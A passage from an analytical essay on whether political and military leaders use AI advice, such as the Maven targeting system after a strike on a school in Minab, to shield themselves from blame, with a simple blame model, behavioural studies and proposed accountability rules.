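The administration also had to defend the principle that humans were in control. Pentagon officials stressed that commanders decided on strikes and that Maven did not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. These statements address the fear that machines choose whom to kill, but they leave humans responsible for the mistake.

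Blaming Maven would have embarrassed a government that had taken credit for it, and Hegseth would have been criticising the central part of his own programme during a war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported in May that senior officials had said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

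Palantir could also have disputed any blame. It told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. A public dispute would probably have drawn more attention to the Pentagon's databases and staff cuts.

Any of these reasons could be enough, and the public record does not show which one mattered. The case is evidence against the idea that leaders will blame AI whenever a military failure gives them the chance, but it is weaker evidence about what they expect before a failure. Someone in the Pentagon may have thought that Maven would protect them if a target proved wrong, then found after the strike that the excuse was too damaging to use. The administration may still blame Maven when it publishes the findings.

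Opponents of the American government made more of the AI's role. At the UN Security Council in late November, Iran's ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, accused the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression. O'Connor published an article the same week with a headline about how AI had betrayed Trump's war, but wrote in it that the machine did not deserve all the blame. In these critics' accounts, the software made the American government look worse. The government did not try to separate itself from the software, unlike Johnson, who blamed a "mutant algorithm".

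### Blame after the changes to Maven

The Pentagon responded to the strike by giving AI more of the checking. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess old intelligence, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also brought more public information into its reviews and tightened its procedures for checking planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

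Some experts want to go further and automatically compare the databases with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag suspicious entries for a human to examine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This might have flagged the school in Minab, and it would be cheap compared with rebuilding the databases.

These checks will also change who is blamed next time. Suppose Maven marks a building as a possible school, a commander orders the strike anyway, and children die. The commander would probably be judged harshly, like the radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. Fear of blame would then make commanders more cautious, and deferring to the software might save lives.

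The danger comes from civilian buildings that Maven does not mark. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, the software marks eight of them, and tired reviewers look closely only at those eight. The other two stay on the list, each with a record that the software checked it and found nothing wrong. A commander who strikes one of them has a better excuse than anyone had in February, even though the check did not make the people inside any safer.

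Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the decision afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine had made it. If officials never assess the results of their strikes, they cannot know how often the software fails to identify a school, and an inquiry would have little basis for deciding whether a commander was right to trust it.

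### Choosing targets and choosing war

Minab is a poor test of whether a head of government can avoid blame by citing an AI's advice. Maven helped Central Command choose what to hit after the government had decided to fight. No report of the investigation describes an AI system advising Trump on whether to go to war. He probably did not choose the school as a target, so at most he could have blamed software used several levels below him.

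The argument about leaders can be tested only if an AI adviser gives a president a recommendation about the war itself, which Maven did not do. For example, an adviser might recommend an attack because it predicts that Iran will ask for peace within two weeks. If the president privately doubts this, attacks anyway and is still fighting nine months later, the public could judge whether the recommendation was a reason to blame the president less.

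Software that only selects targets can still influence the decision to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory. A president who hears that the armed forces can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect an easy war, although the targeting system was not designed to predict how the enemy would respond. This kind of influence gives a leader very little protection from blame, because the leader, rather than an adviser or the software, drew the conclusion about victory.

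The war seems to have hurt Trump politically. He and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that it probably contributed to Republican losses in the 3 November midterm elections. There is no evidence that voters were more forgiving because AI helped choose the targets, though nobody has separated their views on the school from those on the long and unpopular war.

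## Would a leader who wants protection stop questioning the advice?

The staff who prepared target lists for the war with Iran had little time to question Maven's suggestions. A head of government deciding whether to start a war usually has more time, but may prefer not to look for flaws in the advice, because finding one would make following it harder to excuse. Economists call this kind of avoidance strategic ignorance.

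Whether a leader gains by asking depends on who learns the answer, and on what they would think of a leader who ignored it.

### When a free question costs too much

In the same simple model, a failure causes harm of 5, plus blame of 2 if the leader followed the recommendation or 10 if the leader overrode it. This leader follows any recommendation with more than about a 32% chance of being right. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a strike, and the leader thinks the recommendation is 70% likely to be right. The leader could first have analysts check whether the troops in the satellite images might only be on exercise. The check would take no time or money, and it would raise a doubt about 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

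Out of 100 such recommendations, 30 are wrong and 70 are right. The check raises doubts about 24 of the wrong ones and 14 of the right ones. A leader who never asks will fail 30 times. A leader who asks, and overrides whenever the check raises a doubt, will fail 20 times, by following the 6 wrong recommendations that raised no doubt and rejecting the 14 right ones that did.

A leader who doesn't question the recommendation follows it, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. If the leader questions it and any doubt stays private, the expected loss is the same, because the leader follows the advice even when a doubt arises. Of the 38 recommendations that raise a doubt, 14 (37%) are right, which is above the leader's 32% threshold for following the advice.

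Now suppose the doubt goes on record, and critics would assign blame of 10 for following the advice despite it. The leader would then override the advice after a doubt, with expected blame of 0.14 × 15 = 2.1. Wrong recommendations that raised no doubt add 0.06 × 7 = 0.42, for a total of 2.52. The leader can expect less blame by not asking, even though asking would prevent a third of the failures.

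| If the question raises a doubt | Cost without asking | Cost of asking | Does the leader ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else learns of it | 2.1 | 2.1 | It makes no difference |
| Critics learn of it, and blame the leader 10 for a failure either way | 2.1 | 2.52 | No |
| Critics learn of it, and blame the leader 10 for following but only 2 for overriding | 2.1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Blame for any failure is always 6 | 3.3 | 2.2 | Yes |

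The bottom row shows that fear of blame does not discourage questions if the leader expects the same blame whatever happens.

The third row matters because a doubt on record can also help a leader, by giving a reason for overriding the machine that critics may accept. In this example, the leader would ask whether the doubt reduced the blame for a failed override from 10 to below 7.

The leader's choice also depends on how reliable the check is. If it wrongly cast doubt on only 10% of right recommendations, the leader's loss from asking would be 1.47, and they would ask even with the doubt on record. A leader who wants protection avoids questions with unclear answers, and questions about an enemy's intentions usually have them. This leader avoids only a question whose answer they would have ignored in private, so not asking doesn't change the strike's chance of failing. But the government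 loses the chance for somebody else, such as a sceptical minister, to act on the answer.

An AI adviser could make a leader either less or more willing to question advice. A prime minister can raise a doubt privately with a general, and nobody will write it down. A question typed into an AI system normally leaves a log, so the doubt is more likely to end up on record. But a leader who is embarrassed to ask a room of generals a basic question might ask an AI system, provided that the log stays private.

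### Choosing not to know

People do avoid free information that would make a convenient choice harder to justify. The best-known demonstration is *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and their choice also set a stranger's payment. In one version, they knew the stranger would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5. About three-quarters took the $5.

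In another version, the stranger's two payments might have been swapped, in which case taking the $6 was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the $6 option was in fact the unfair one, fewer than four in ten chose the fair split. Many people seem to have preferred not to know, although they would have chosen the fair split if they had known.

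Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters could not link a choice to a person. This suggests that the participants wanted to avoid thinking badly of themselves as well as to protect their reputations.

Participants in the game lost nothing by not clicking, because only the stranger could suffer. A leader who does not ask becomes more likely to fail, and a failed war usually hurts the leader too. If the leader in the model counted the harm as 50 instead of 5, asking would cut the expected loss from 15.6 to 11.52, even with the doubt on record. Strategic ignorance is therefore most plausible when a leader would care more about the embarrassment of failure than about the harm itself, which is more likely with a small raid than with an invasion.

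Leaders may also find it easier to stop questioning the advice when their colleagues have stopped too. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay on such experiments, argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it. In a cabinet where nobody has questioned the system, whichever minister questions it first implies that the others have been careless.

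### Convenient beliefs about the machine

A leader might also avoid asking questions by sincerely coming to believe they are unnecessary. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found signs of such motivated belief in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants could choose which of two charities would receive a donation or hand the choice to a delegate, which was an AI for some and another participant for the rest. One charity would spend $5 on a mosquito net for one child, and the other would spend $7 on vitamin A for seven children.

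More people delegated to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, whose participants were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the human. In the second, which had broader samples of Germans and Americans, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the human.

In the second experiment, Hüholt and Szech also asked all participants to rate AI's ability to make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants faced a choice that could lead to a real donation, while others only imagined it. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Among people who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the groups should have started with similar opinions. People apparently thought better of AI when it could relieve them of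 a real decision.

The effect was small, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. Participants gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. They also handed over the whole decision instead of taking advice, and nobody was going to blame them for it. Still, in the first experiment, about 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, while only 4% of those who delegated to a person said the same of that person. Those who chose a person were much more likely to cite a wish to hand over responsibility. AI may give people a more respectable reason for avoiding a decision, although some may just have thought it was good at the task.

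Even a modest change in belief can make a question seem pointless. Suppose blame is 6 in every case, so the leader has no reason to fear the answer. If the recommendation has a 70% chance of being right, asking is clearly worthwhile. But a leader who has drifted into thinking the chance is 80% expects to fail 20% of the time, whether they follow the recommendation without asking or ask and act on the answer. The question looks useless to them, although the real risk of failure without it is still 30%. An inquiry that examined this leader's private notes would find no evidence of doubt.

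People may also stop questioning without any motive. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Having access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether participants requested it or it appeared on the screen unasked. Participants with access were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them more careful, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. A leader could therefore fail to ask a question because a fluent answer had removed the feeling of not knowing, which is closer to automation bias than to strategic ignorance.

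### Moral buffers and misplaced responsibility

Several writers think AI advice makes leaders feel less responsible and therefore less careful. On this view, a leader stops asking hard questions because the decision no longer seems entirely theirs, whether or not anyone else will blame them.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the harm they do, either because the victims are far away or because users see the system as a legitimate authority. Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. About 70% refused to continue when they could see the stranger, but only 35% refused when the stranger was somewhere else.

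Milgram's experiments did not involve a computer adviser, so they support the argument only by analogy. Distance is also a weak explanation for heads of government, who have nearly always been far from the people they order others to attack. Distance doesn't reliably produce detachment either. Filler (2026) points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that drone operators often feel disturbingly close to people they have watched for days. Seeing the computer as an authority is more relevant to leaders, because a recommendation can make an order feel like something the leader merely approved.

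Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available and blocked any others as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

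If leaders respond as the participants did, advice alone may not create much of a buffer when they have a real alternative. The risk comes when staff present the AI's recommendation as the only serious option. Participants offered only one action could also have rejected it, but they very rarely did, perhaps because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A president told that the only choices are the recommended strike and doing nothing may feel much the same. However, the participants were not experts, and no real drone crashed.

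Toni Erskine uses "misplaced responsibility" to describe a mistake about who can have duties. In war, leaders have duties of restraint, such as not fighting without a just cause. Erskine argues that current AI systems can't have such duties, because they can't reflect on their reasons and hold themselves to a moral standard. A leader who treats a system as if it had these duties may think it has taken over some of the moral work, when nobody else is doing that work. For example, a defence minister might not ask about likely civilian deaths because the system "has already weighed them".

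Erskine's account combines a moral claim about whether machines can have duties with a prediction that people feel less responsible when they rely on one. Experiments can test only the prediction. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, people who delegated their decision felt less responsible for it than those who decided themselves, and the gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. This may partly be because people who dislike responsibility are more likely to delegate. Hüholt and Szech also cite work by Dong and Bocian, in which people judging decisions made jointly with an AI assigned the AI more responsibility for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. This fits Erskine's account and suggests that people misplace responsibility most readily when it suits them.

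Filler's version is the closest to the argument about blame. Filler thinks commanders may treat a system's output as "moral insulation", because confidence scores and validation checks make a killing feel technically authorised rather than personally chosen. Commanders may also give up their judgment in exchange for "procedural cover". Senior leaders can push accountability down to their subordinates by pleading that they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent a disaster. A leader who has asked no questions can make that plea more convincingly.

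Filler offers these arguments without testing them, and they don't all support the same conclusion. For example, Filler notes that an AI system's detailed records could make it easier to hold a commander to account. In the model, such records might make a leader more or less likely to question the advice, depending on how critics would treat an override that the leader could justify.

### Questioning only the unwelcome advice

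Leaders who want protection may question only the advice they dislike. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) found something similar in interviews with 27 judges from four large American criminal courts. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, usually within a few minutes and with a risk score in front of them. They tended to cite the score when it supported a difficult decision and to dismiss it when it did not.

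A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted using a score to justify refusing a victim who wanted someone locked up. Another, called Garcia, rejected a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched Garcia detain a man with a low score because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Many judges opened their hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When a score did not suit them, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave other reasons.

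Self-protection is only one explanation for this. Garcia had specific reasons in both cases, and it makes sense to examine a surprising recommendation more closely than an expected one. The judges were also describing their own behaviour, and Esthappan did not measure how often they questioned a score or whether doing so changed their decisions. But judges in two of the courts faced re-election, and several said they feared ending up in the news. Esthappan concludes that agreeing with a score let judges shift accountability to it.

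The model also predicts that leaders will question advice selectively. Suppose the leader thinks a recommendation has only a 20% chance of being right. Overriding it without asking fails 20% of the time, so the expected blame is 0.2 × 15 = 3. If the leader instead asks the same question as before, and follows the advice whenever the answer raises no doubt, the chance of failure is still 20%. However, 16 of every 20 failures now come after following the advice, so the expected blame falls to 1.72. Asking the question greatly reduces the leader's expected blame without making the country any better off. A leader who wants protection therefore has a reason to question advice they expect to reject and to avoid questioning advice they expect to follow.

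Selective questioning can be more dangerous than asking no questions. A leader who is keen to fight might receive 100 recommendations to strike and 100 to hold back, with 70 of each 100 being right. The leader's questions work as well as before, and the leader overrides the recommendation whenever one raises a doubt.

| What the leader questions | Mistaken strikes | Mistaken decisions to hold back |
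|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Every recommendation | 20 | 20 |
| Only recommendations to hold back | 44 | 6 |

The leader who questions only the cautious advice makes 50 mistakes, compared with 60 for one who questions nothing, but almost all of the 50 are attacks that should not have happened. This leader could also truthfully tell an inquiry that they had often challenged the system.

### Looking like a rubber stamp

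Fear of blame can also make a leader question advice more. In the drunk-driver experiment, respondents who thought the judge should have exercised more independent judgment also blamed the judge more. A leader who expects that reaction needs some evidence of having thought independently. Thomas, one of Esthappan's judges, claimed not to care what the public thought of the decisions but did care "if they think I'm not paying attention", and so took extra care to prepare for hearings.

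An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes, suggests that having to justify decisions can make people more careful with a computer's advice. Participants flew simulated flights with a computer aid. Those who had to justify their strategies and results were less likely to follow the aid's mistakes or miss problems it had not pointed out, and they performed better overall. But unlike a leader deciding about war, the participants could defend themselves best by being right, and they had ways of checking the aid. A leader may have no good way to check a prediction about an enemy's plans.

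In the model, the leader follows the advice without questioning it because doing so brings a loss of 2.1, compared with 2.52 for asking. The two losses would be equal if critics assigned blame of 3.4, instead of 2, to a leader who had followed the advice without asking anything. With any more blame than that, the leader would ask.

However, a leader who only wants to look careful can ask questions that are unlikely to uncover problems. "Are you confident in this assessment?" looks good in the minutes but rarely raises a doubt, while "Which report, if it were false, would reverse the recommendation?" might force the leader to abandon the plan. Critics who can't tell these questions apart will reward both equally, and the leader will get the appearance of care for 2.1 instead of 2.52.

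Even a sincere request for reasons may not test the advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendations on moral questions had little influence by themselves, but when they came with reasons they swayed people about as much as the opinion of a human majority. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed advice whether or not it came with reasons, and whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. It concluded that people welcome any easy way out of a dilemma. The two studies disagree on whether reasons matter, but neither suggests that a leader who asks an AI for reasons will become more sceptical. Asking a different source to look for mistakes would be a better test.

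A leader might also ask many good questions about the wrong thing. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that AI advice on using force could distract leaders from the right questions as well as give them wrong answers. Renic's example is NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. A capable system would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory. Questioning that prediction would not have helped, because the important question was what would happen to Libya afterwards. This is a philosopher's argument, not a finding, and a leader could also ask an AI about the aftermath. But a precise-looking probability of victory may well attract more attention than a vague worry about what comes next.

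### Questions from rivals and legislators

Other people can still ask the questions a leader avoids. In August 2013 the British government wanted Parliament's support for military action against Syria over a chemical attack. It published a summary of the intelligence, and members of Parliament spent hours questioning the case. Many of them remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq. The government lost the vote by 285 to 272.

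If a rival raises the doubt before the decision, ignorance no longer protects the leader. In the model, the doubt is then on record whether or not the leader asked about it, so the expected cost is 2.52 either way. A leader who expects this may as well ask first and have time to prepare an answer or change the plan. Rivals have a strong motive to look for flaws, and AI makes this easier, since an opposition party can now use its own system to critique the government's published case within hours.

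This protection has limits. Rivals can question only what they can see, and the AI's recommendation and most of the evidence behind it will usually be secret. If an opposition attacks every recommendation regardless of its quality, the leader cannot learn from its doubts which ones are wrong. The leader's own party may have a majority and not want to embarrass the government.

Legislators may also prefer not to know about weaknesses in the advice. Before the US Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorise war with Iraq in October 2002, senators could read a classified intelligence estimate that contained serious disagreements about Iraq's weapons. Only a handful are thought to have read all of it. Most of the others were probably busy or trusted the summary, but a senator who had read the disagreements and voted for war would have found it harder to claim later that the intelligence had misled them.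 An AI recommendation could tempt legislators, like the leader, to leave the advice unquestioned, particularly if they would rather support a popular war than find out whether the advice behind it was sound.

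## Can rules about responsibility keep leaders questioning AI advice?

Legislators who would rather not examine the advice themselves can still make rules about how leaders use it. Such a rule could lead leaders to question the advice more by changing the blame they expect, or by correcting a mistaken belief, such as that the AI shares responsibility for the decision. Nobody seems to have tested the main proposals on political leaders, so the evidence about blame is only an indirect test of them.

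### A human must decide

After President Trump and President Xi met in 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks included the agreement. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons for years. Erskine and Miller mention an American pledge in 2022, a joint pledge by France, Britain and the United States the same year, and an agreement between President Biden and Xi in November 2024. Keeping a human in the loop is also becoming the default safeguard in American civilian government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

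These rules could stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but they do not address leaders' deference to its advice. The leader in the simple model already makes the final decision. A leader who thinks a recommended strike has only a 40% chance of being right, but orders it anyway for fear of blame, has obeyed the rules. Under them, the leader can no longer claim that the machine decided, but can still claim to have followed the best advice.

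In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Küsters and Conradie argue that human oversight of military AI often meets requirements only in name. The causes they list include incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability.

Erskine and Miller also doubt that the human in the loop will oversee only one system. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and each may develop its own AI systems, so a president could receive several conflicting recommendations. This might make it politically safer to override a system, because a leader who rejects one system's advice can cite another's. But a leader who already wants a war can choose whichever system recommends one.

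A stricter rule would specify what the human must be able to do. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a basic log records what happened, when, and whether the system had permission, but not whether a human had the authority and time to intervene. Adding that information would expose a government that gave its leader only two minutes to object, but it wouldn't show whether a leader who had two days asked any questions.

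### Somebody to answer for the machine

Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina in Germany, worries that nobody will be clearly responsible for a decision that AI has shaped. For example, a system might wrongly recommend a strike because a developer mislabelled some data, an officer connected the wrong radar feed, and an analyst asked a leading question. Each person can say the others were mostly at fault, and the machine can't be held responsible because it is not a moral agent.

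In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes that somebody should take responsibility for the output of an AI system, since the system cannot bear responsibility itself. To make this possible, a government would set up an AI oversight body to advise on decisions to use force. The body would sit within the military and have strong links to politics, law and industry. Its members would include experts in ethics, law and technology, people from civil society, developers and decision-makers.

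Such a body could ask the questions that a leader avoids. If it put its doubts on record before the decision, the leader would no longer gain by not asking, just as when a political rival raises the doubt first.

However, the oversight body might also protect the leader from blame better than the AI does. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegating an unfair choice to a person reduced the delegator's punishment about twice as much as delegating it to a die. The public can't punish an AI system, but it can demand that the body's members resign, so making them responsible for the AI may give the leader a scapegoat.

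Suppose a failure would bring blame of 6 whether the leader followed or overrode the AI. The threshold in the simple model is then 50%. If the body's approval reduces the blame for following to 2, the threshold falls to about 39%. If critics also consider it reckless to reject approved advice, and the blame for overriding rises to 10, the threshold falls to about 32%. The real effect might be much smaller, since a probation officer's advice protected the judge in the drunk-driver experiment no better than an algorithm's did. But leaders would still defer if they expected the body to protect them.

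An oversight body might also make people trust the AI more than the body's checks justify. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that their trust in AI depended partly on human oversight and on regulation, particularly international regulation. An officer who knows the body exists may ask fewer questions, assuming it has already asked them.

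These problems would be smaller if the body assessed the system and the evidence but never approved a decision to fight. For example, it could tell the leader that the AI had twice misread similar troop movements, and leave the leader to decide what to do and defend the result. The government would also have to protect the body's independence. Developers should not assess their own products, and a prime minister who can appoint and dismiss the members will probably get a friendly body.

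The timing of a challenge also matters. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a record made only after the decision shows that somebody heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything. A body that can neither delay a decision nor alert a parliamentary committee could document its objection to a war thoroughly, but only after the war had begun.

### Reminding leaders that the decision is theirs

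Sienknecht's proposal also appears in the 2025 policy recommendations of an Australian National University project on AI and the decision to go to war. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine recommends teaching political and military leaders that the outputs of such systems are "data-driven guesses". Erskine also recommends that governments state explicitly that an AI's guidance does not shift or dilute leaders' responsibility.

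Erskine wants designers to make the same point by avoiding humanlike features, warning users about a system's limits and including cues that remind them of their own responsibility. For example, instead of "I recommend a strike", the screen might read "The model ranked a strike above two alternatives. You must decide."

Such cues are meant to counter the belief that a machine can take over some of the leader's duties. Participants in Hüholt and Szech's experiment felt less responsible after delegating to an AI, which is some evidence that people feel this way. But in the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt clearly less responsible only when the system left them a single action. Showing a leader several workable options might therefore preserve their sense of responsibility better than a reminder would.

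A leader who knows the decision is theirs may still follow the AI for protection from blame. The on-screen reminder could reduce this deference if it made the leader expect much more blame for any failure, since the difference in blame between following and overriding the AI would then matter less. It probably would not do this for a president, who already expects to answer for a lost war.

Warnings can also protect the wrong people. A company that prints "verify before use" under every recommendation has prepared a defence and shifted some of the blame to users who may have been unable to verify anything. Staff may stop reading a warning that appears every time. An aide might also leave it out of the leader's briefing so that the leader can later say they never saw it.

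A course for officials could also try to correct the belief that following an algorithm reduces blame. It could teach them that an algorithm's advice hardly changed how people blamed a judge. But to be honest, it would also have to teach them that jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for contradicting an AI, so some leaders might finish the course more afraid of overriding an AI than before.

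In the same policy report, Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo makes the more practical recommendation that governments set up a "challenge function" for intelligence that AI helped produce, and get staff used to questioning it before a crisis begins. If staff challenge every recommendation, a question no longer suggests that the leader distrusts that particular one. The leader also cannot question only unwelcome advice, a habit that in the earlier example led to more than twice as many mistaken strikes as questioning everything.

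Routine challenges have drawbacks. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, describes a hypothetical case in which slow AI governance delays a state's decisions enough to weaken deterrence. Challengers who owe their promotions to the leader may also learn to ask easy questions.

### When the records are missing

War inquiries normally rely on minutes, memos and emails to establish who knew what. Sarah Logan, an international relations scholar at the Australian National University, points out that AI systems do not produce such records of how they reached a conclusion. Logan argues that inquiries can still hold people to account, according to a summary in the university's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*. Her model is the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, which had to judge events without complete records, using technologies that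 its judges did not fully understand.

Logan draws on three of the tribunal's practices. The first is corroboration. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, shell casings, tissue residue and aerial photographs supported survivors' accounts of mass executions. The second is contestability, or giving the other side a chance to attack the evidence. In the Popović case, defence experts challenged the DNA matching that prosecutors had used to identify victims, and the judges concluded that the challenge had strengthened the case for the reliability of the matching. The third is authentication, or deciding whether evidence comes from a reliable source. The tribunal admitted American satellite images of suspected mass graves even though the United States would not allow the court to discuss how it had made them.

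An inquiry into an AI-supported war could compare the AI's recommendation with the original intelligence reports, let rival experts criticise the system, and trace where its data came from. It could also run competing AI systems on the same evidence to see what other advice the leader might have received.

Ignorance becomes a less reliable excuse if an inquiry might later prove that any careful leader would have questioned the advice. In the model of the leader who avoids a question, the harm to the leader is 2.1 for following the advice without asking and 2.52 for asking, because asking would put a doubt on record. Suppose the inquiry's finding would raise the blame for failure from 2 to 10. Asking then becomes the safer choice if the leader thinks the chance of that finding is more than 17.5%. Inquiries can therefore change behaviour even if they seldom succeed, provided leaders know in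 advance that they might.

Corroboration works well for establishing what happened, but it is less suited to showing what a leader privately thought, which is what deference depends on. In 2004 the tribunal's appeals judges accepted that Krstić had known others intended genocide, but found too little evidence that he shared their intention. They replaced his conviction for committing genocide with one for aiding and abetting it. An inquiry would have similar trouble proving that a prime minister did not believe the advice.

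The satellite images also show the risk of an inquiry trusting an AI's output because it came from a respected defence agency. The leader could then avoid blame by citing advice that nobody can test. The policy report edited by Erskine notes that organisations can easily document an AI's output and cite it as the deciding factor, even if nobody can explain how the system produced it. Records also do not help the public if the government keeps them secret. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a state could have all the evidence that international law requires and disclose none of it at home.

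Some AI systems may leave better records than Logan expects. Filler argues that they can log the information they considered and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people under stress would. But the log would not explain why the leader accepted the advice.

### Recording the leader's judgment first

A government could require leaders to write down their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. For example, a leader might write that a strike has only a 40% chance of being the right choice because the enemy's troops may just be on exercise. If the AI then recommends a strike and the leader orders one, an inquiry can ask what changed the leader's mind.

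The rule should make following the advice a weaker excuse and overriding it easier to defend. If expected blame rose from 2 to 6 for following the advice and fell from 10 to 6 for overriding it, the leader's threshold would return to 50%. The follow-up experiment on radiologists gives some support for this, since participants were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result.

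The leader might also stick to the first judgment to look consistent. Participants in Almog's experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they switched less often when they expected a stranger to review their changes. A leader might worry that opponents would portray a sensible change of mind as giving in to a computer.

Recording leaders' doubts can deter them from asking questions, but they cannot avoid this record by staying silent, because the rule requires them to enter a first judgment whatever they think. A leader could still write that the arguments are "finely balanced", or have an aide find out what the system will recommend. Requiring a probability would address the vague wording but would not stop the leader from learning the recommendation early. If AI has already selected and summarised the intelligence, the leader's first judgment will not be fully independent.

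### Predictions without recommendations

A ministry could have its AI adviser estimate the chance of an attack, or the likely casualties, without recommending what to do. The leader could then not claim to have followed a recommendation or be accused of ignoring one. Results from Kentucky's bail courts suggest that leaving out the recommendation could change decisions.

Predictions are also easier to check than recommendations. If the system predicts an attack within two days and the government waits, everyone will soon know whether the prediction was right. A recommendation to start a war is much harder to assess because, as *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) points out, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But if the government strikes first, it loses the best test of the prediction, which is to wait and see whether the attack comes.

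A frightening prediction can pressure a leader as much as a recommendation can, because if the leader waits and an attack follows, critics can accuse the leader of ignoring the warning. Erskine uses the term "predicted permissibility" for the risk that an AI's unwarranted certainty will make a war seem justified. A precise forecast of an enemy attack could help a government claim that it had to strike in self-defence.

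Officials can also turn a prediction back into a recommendation. If military doctrine is to strike when the chance of an attack exceeds 70%, a prediction of 71% amounts to a recommendation to strike. Kentucky's legislature did something similar when it attached advice to risk levels that judges already had.

Asking for predictions about every serious option would help. The leader might learn that waiting carries a 60% chance of an attack and striking first carries an 80% chance of a wider war. These figures do not establish which option is worse, so the leader would have to explain the choice.

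### Punishing the wrong mistake

After a leader ignores an AI's correct warning and people die, legislators may want tougher penalties for officials who override such systems. Those penalties would increase deference. The table shows how different penalties affect the leader in the simple model, where a failure causes harm of 5.

| Change in blame for a failure | Blame after following | Blame after overriding | The leader follows when p is above |
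|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 7/22, about 0.32 |
| 10 more, only for failed overrides | 2 | 20 | 7/32, about 0.22 |
| 10 more for any failure | 12 | 20 | 17/42, about 0.40 |
| Equal blame for any failure | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |

Even a small burden can matter if it applies only to overrides. Suppose a leader who rejects the advice must defend the decision at a hearing, which adds a burden of 1 whatever the outcome. The threshold falls from 32% to 27%. If the leader must also attend the same hearing after following the advice, the threshold returns to 32%.

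Legal scholars disagree about how strictly to hold people liable when AI contributes to war crimes. Some favour strict liability, under which a person is liable however careful they were. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue instead for adapting the existing rules on commanders and accomplices. Cho, in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would presume the accused is liable unless they can show due diligence in deploying a system likely to create serious risks of unlawful harm.

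These proposals concern crimes, but a similar choice arises over political blame for a failed war. Blaming leaders equally for every failure would encourage them to question AI advice, because in the model they can reduce the blame only by failing less often. It would also punish leaders who did everything right but were unlucky. In practice, the blame might fall only on failed strikes and make leaders too reluctant to act. Cho's approach rewards care directly, but it works only if somebody can recognise that care.

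### Judging how leaders decide

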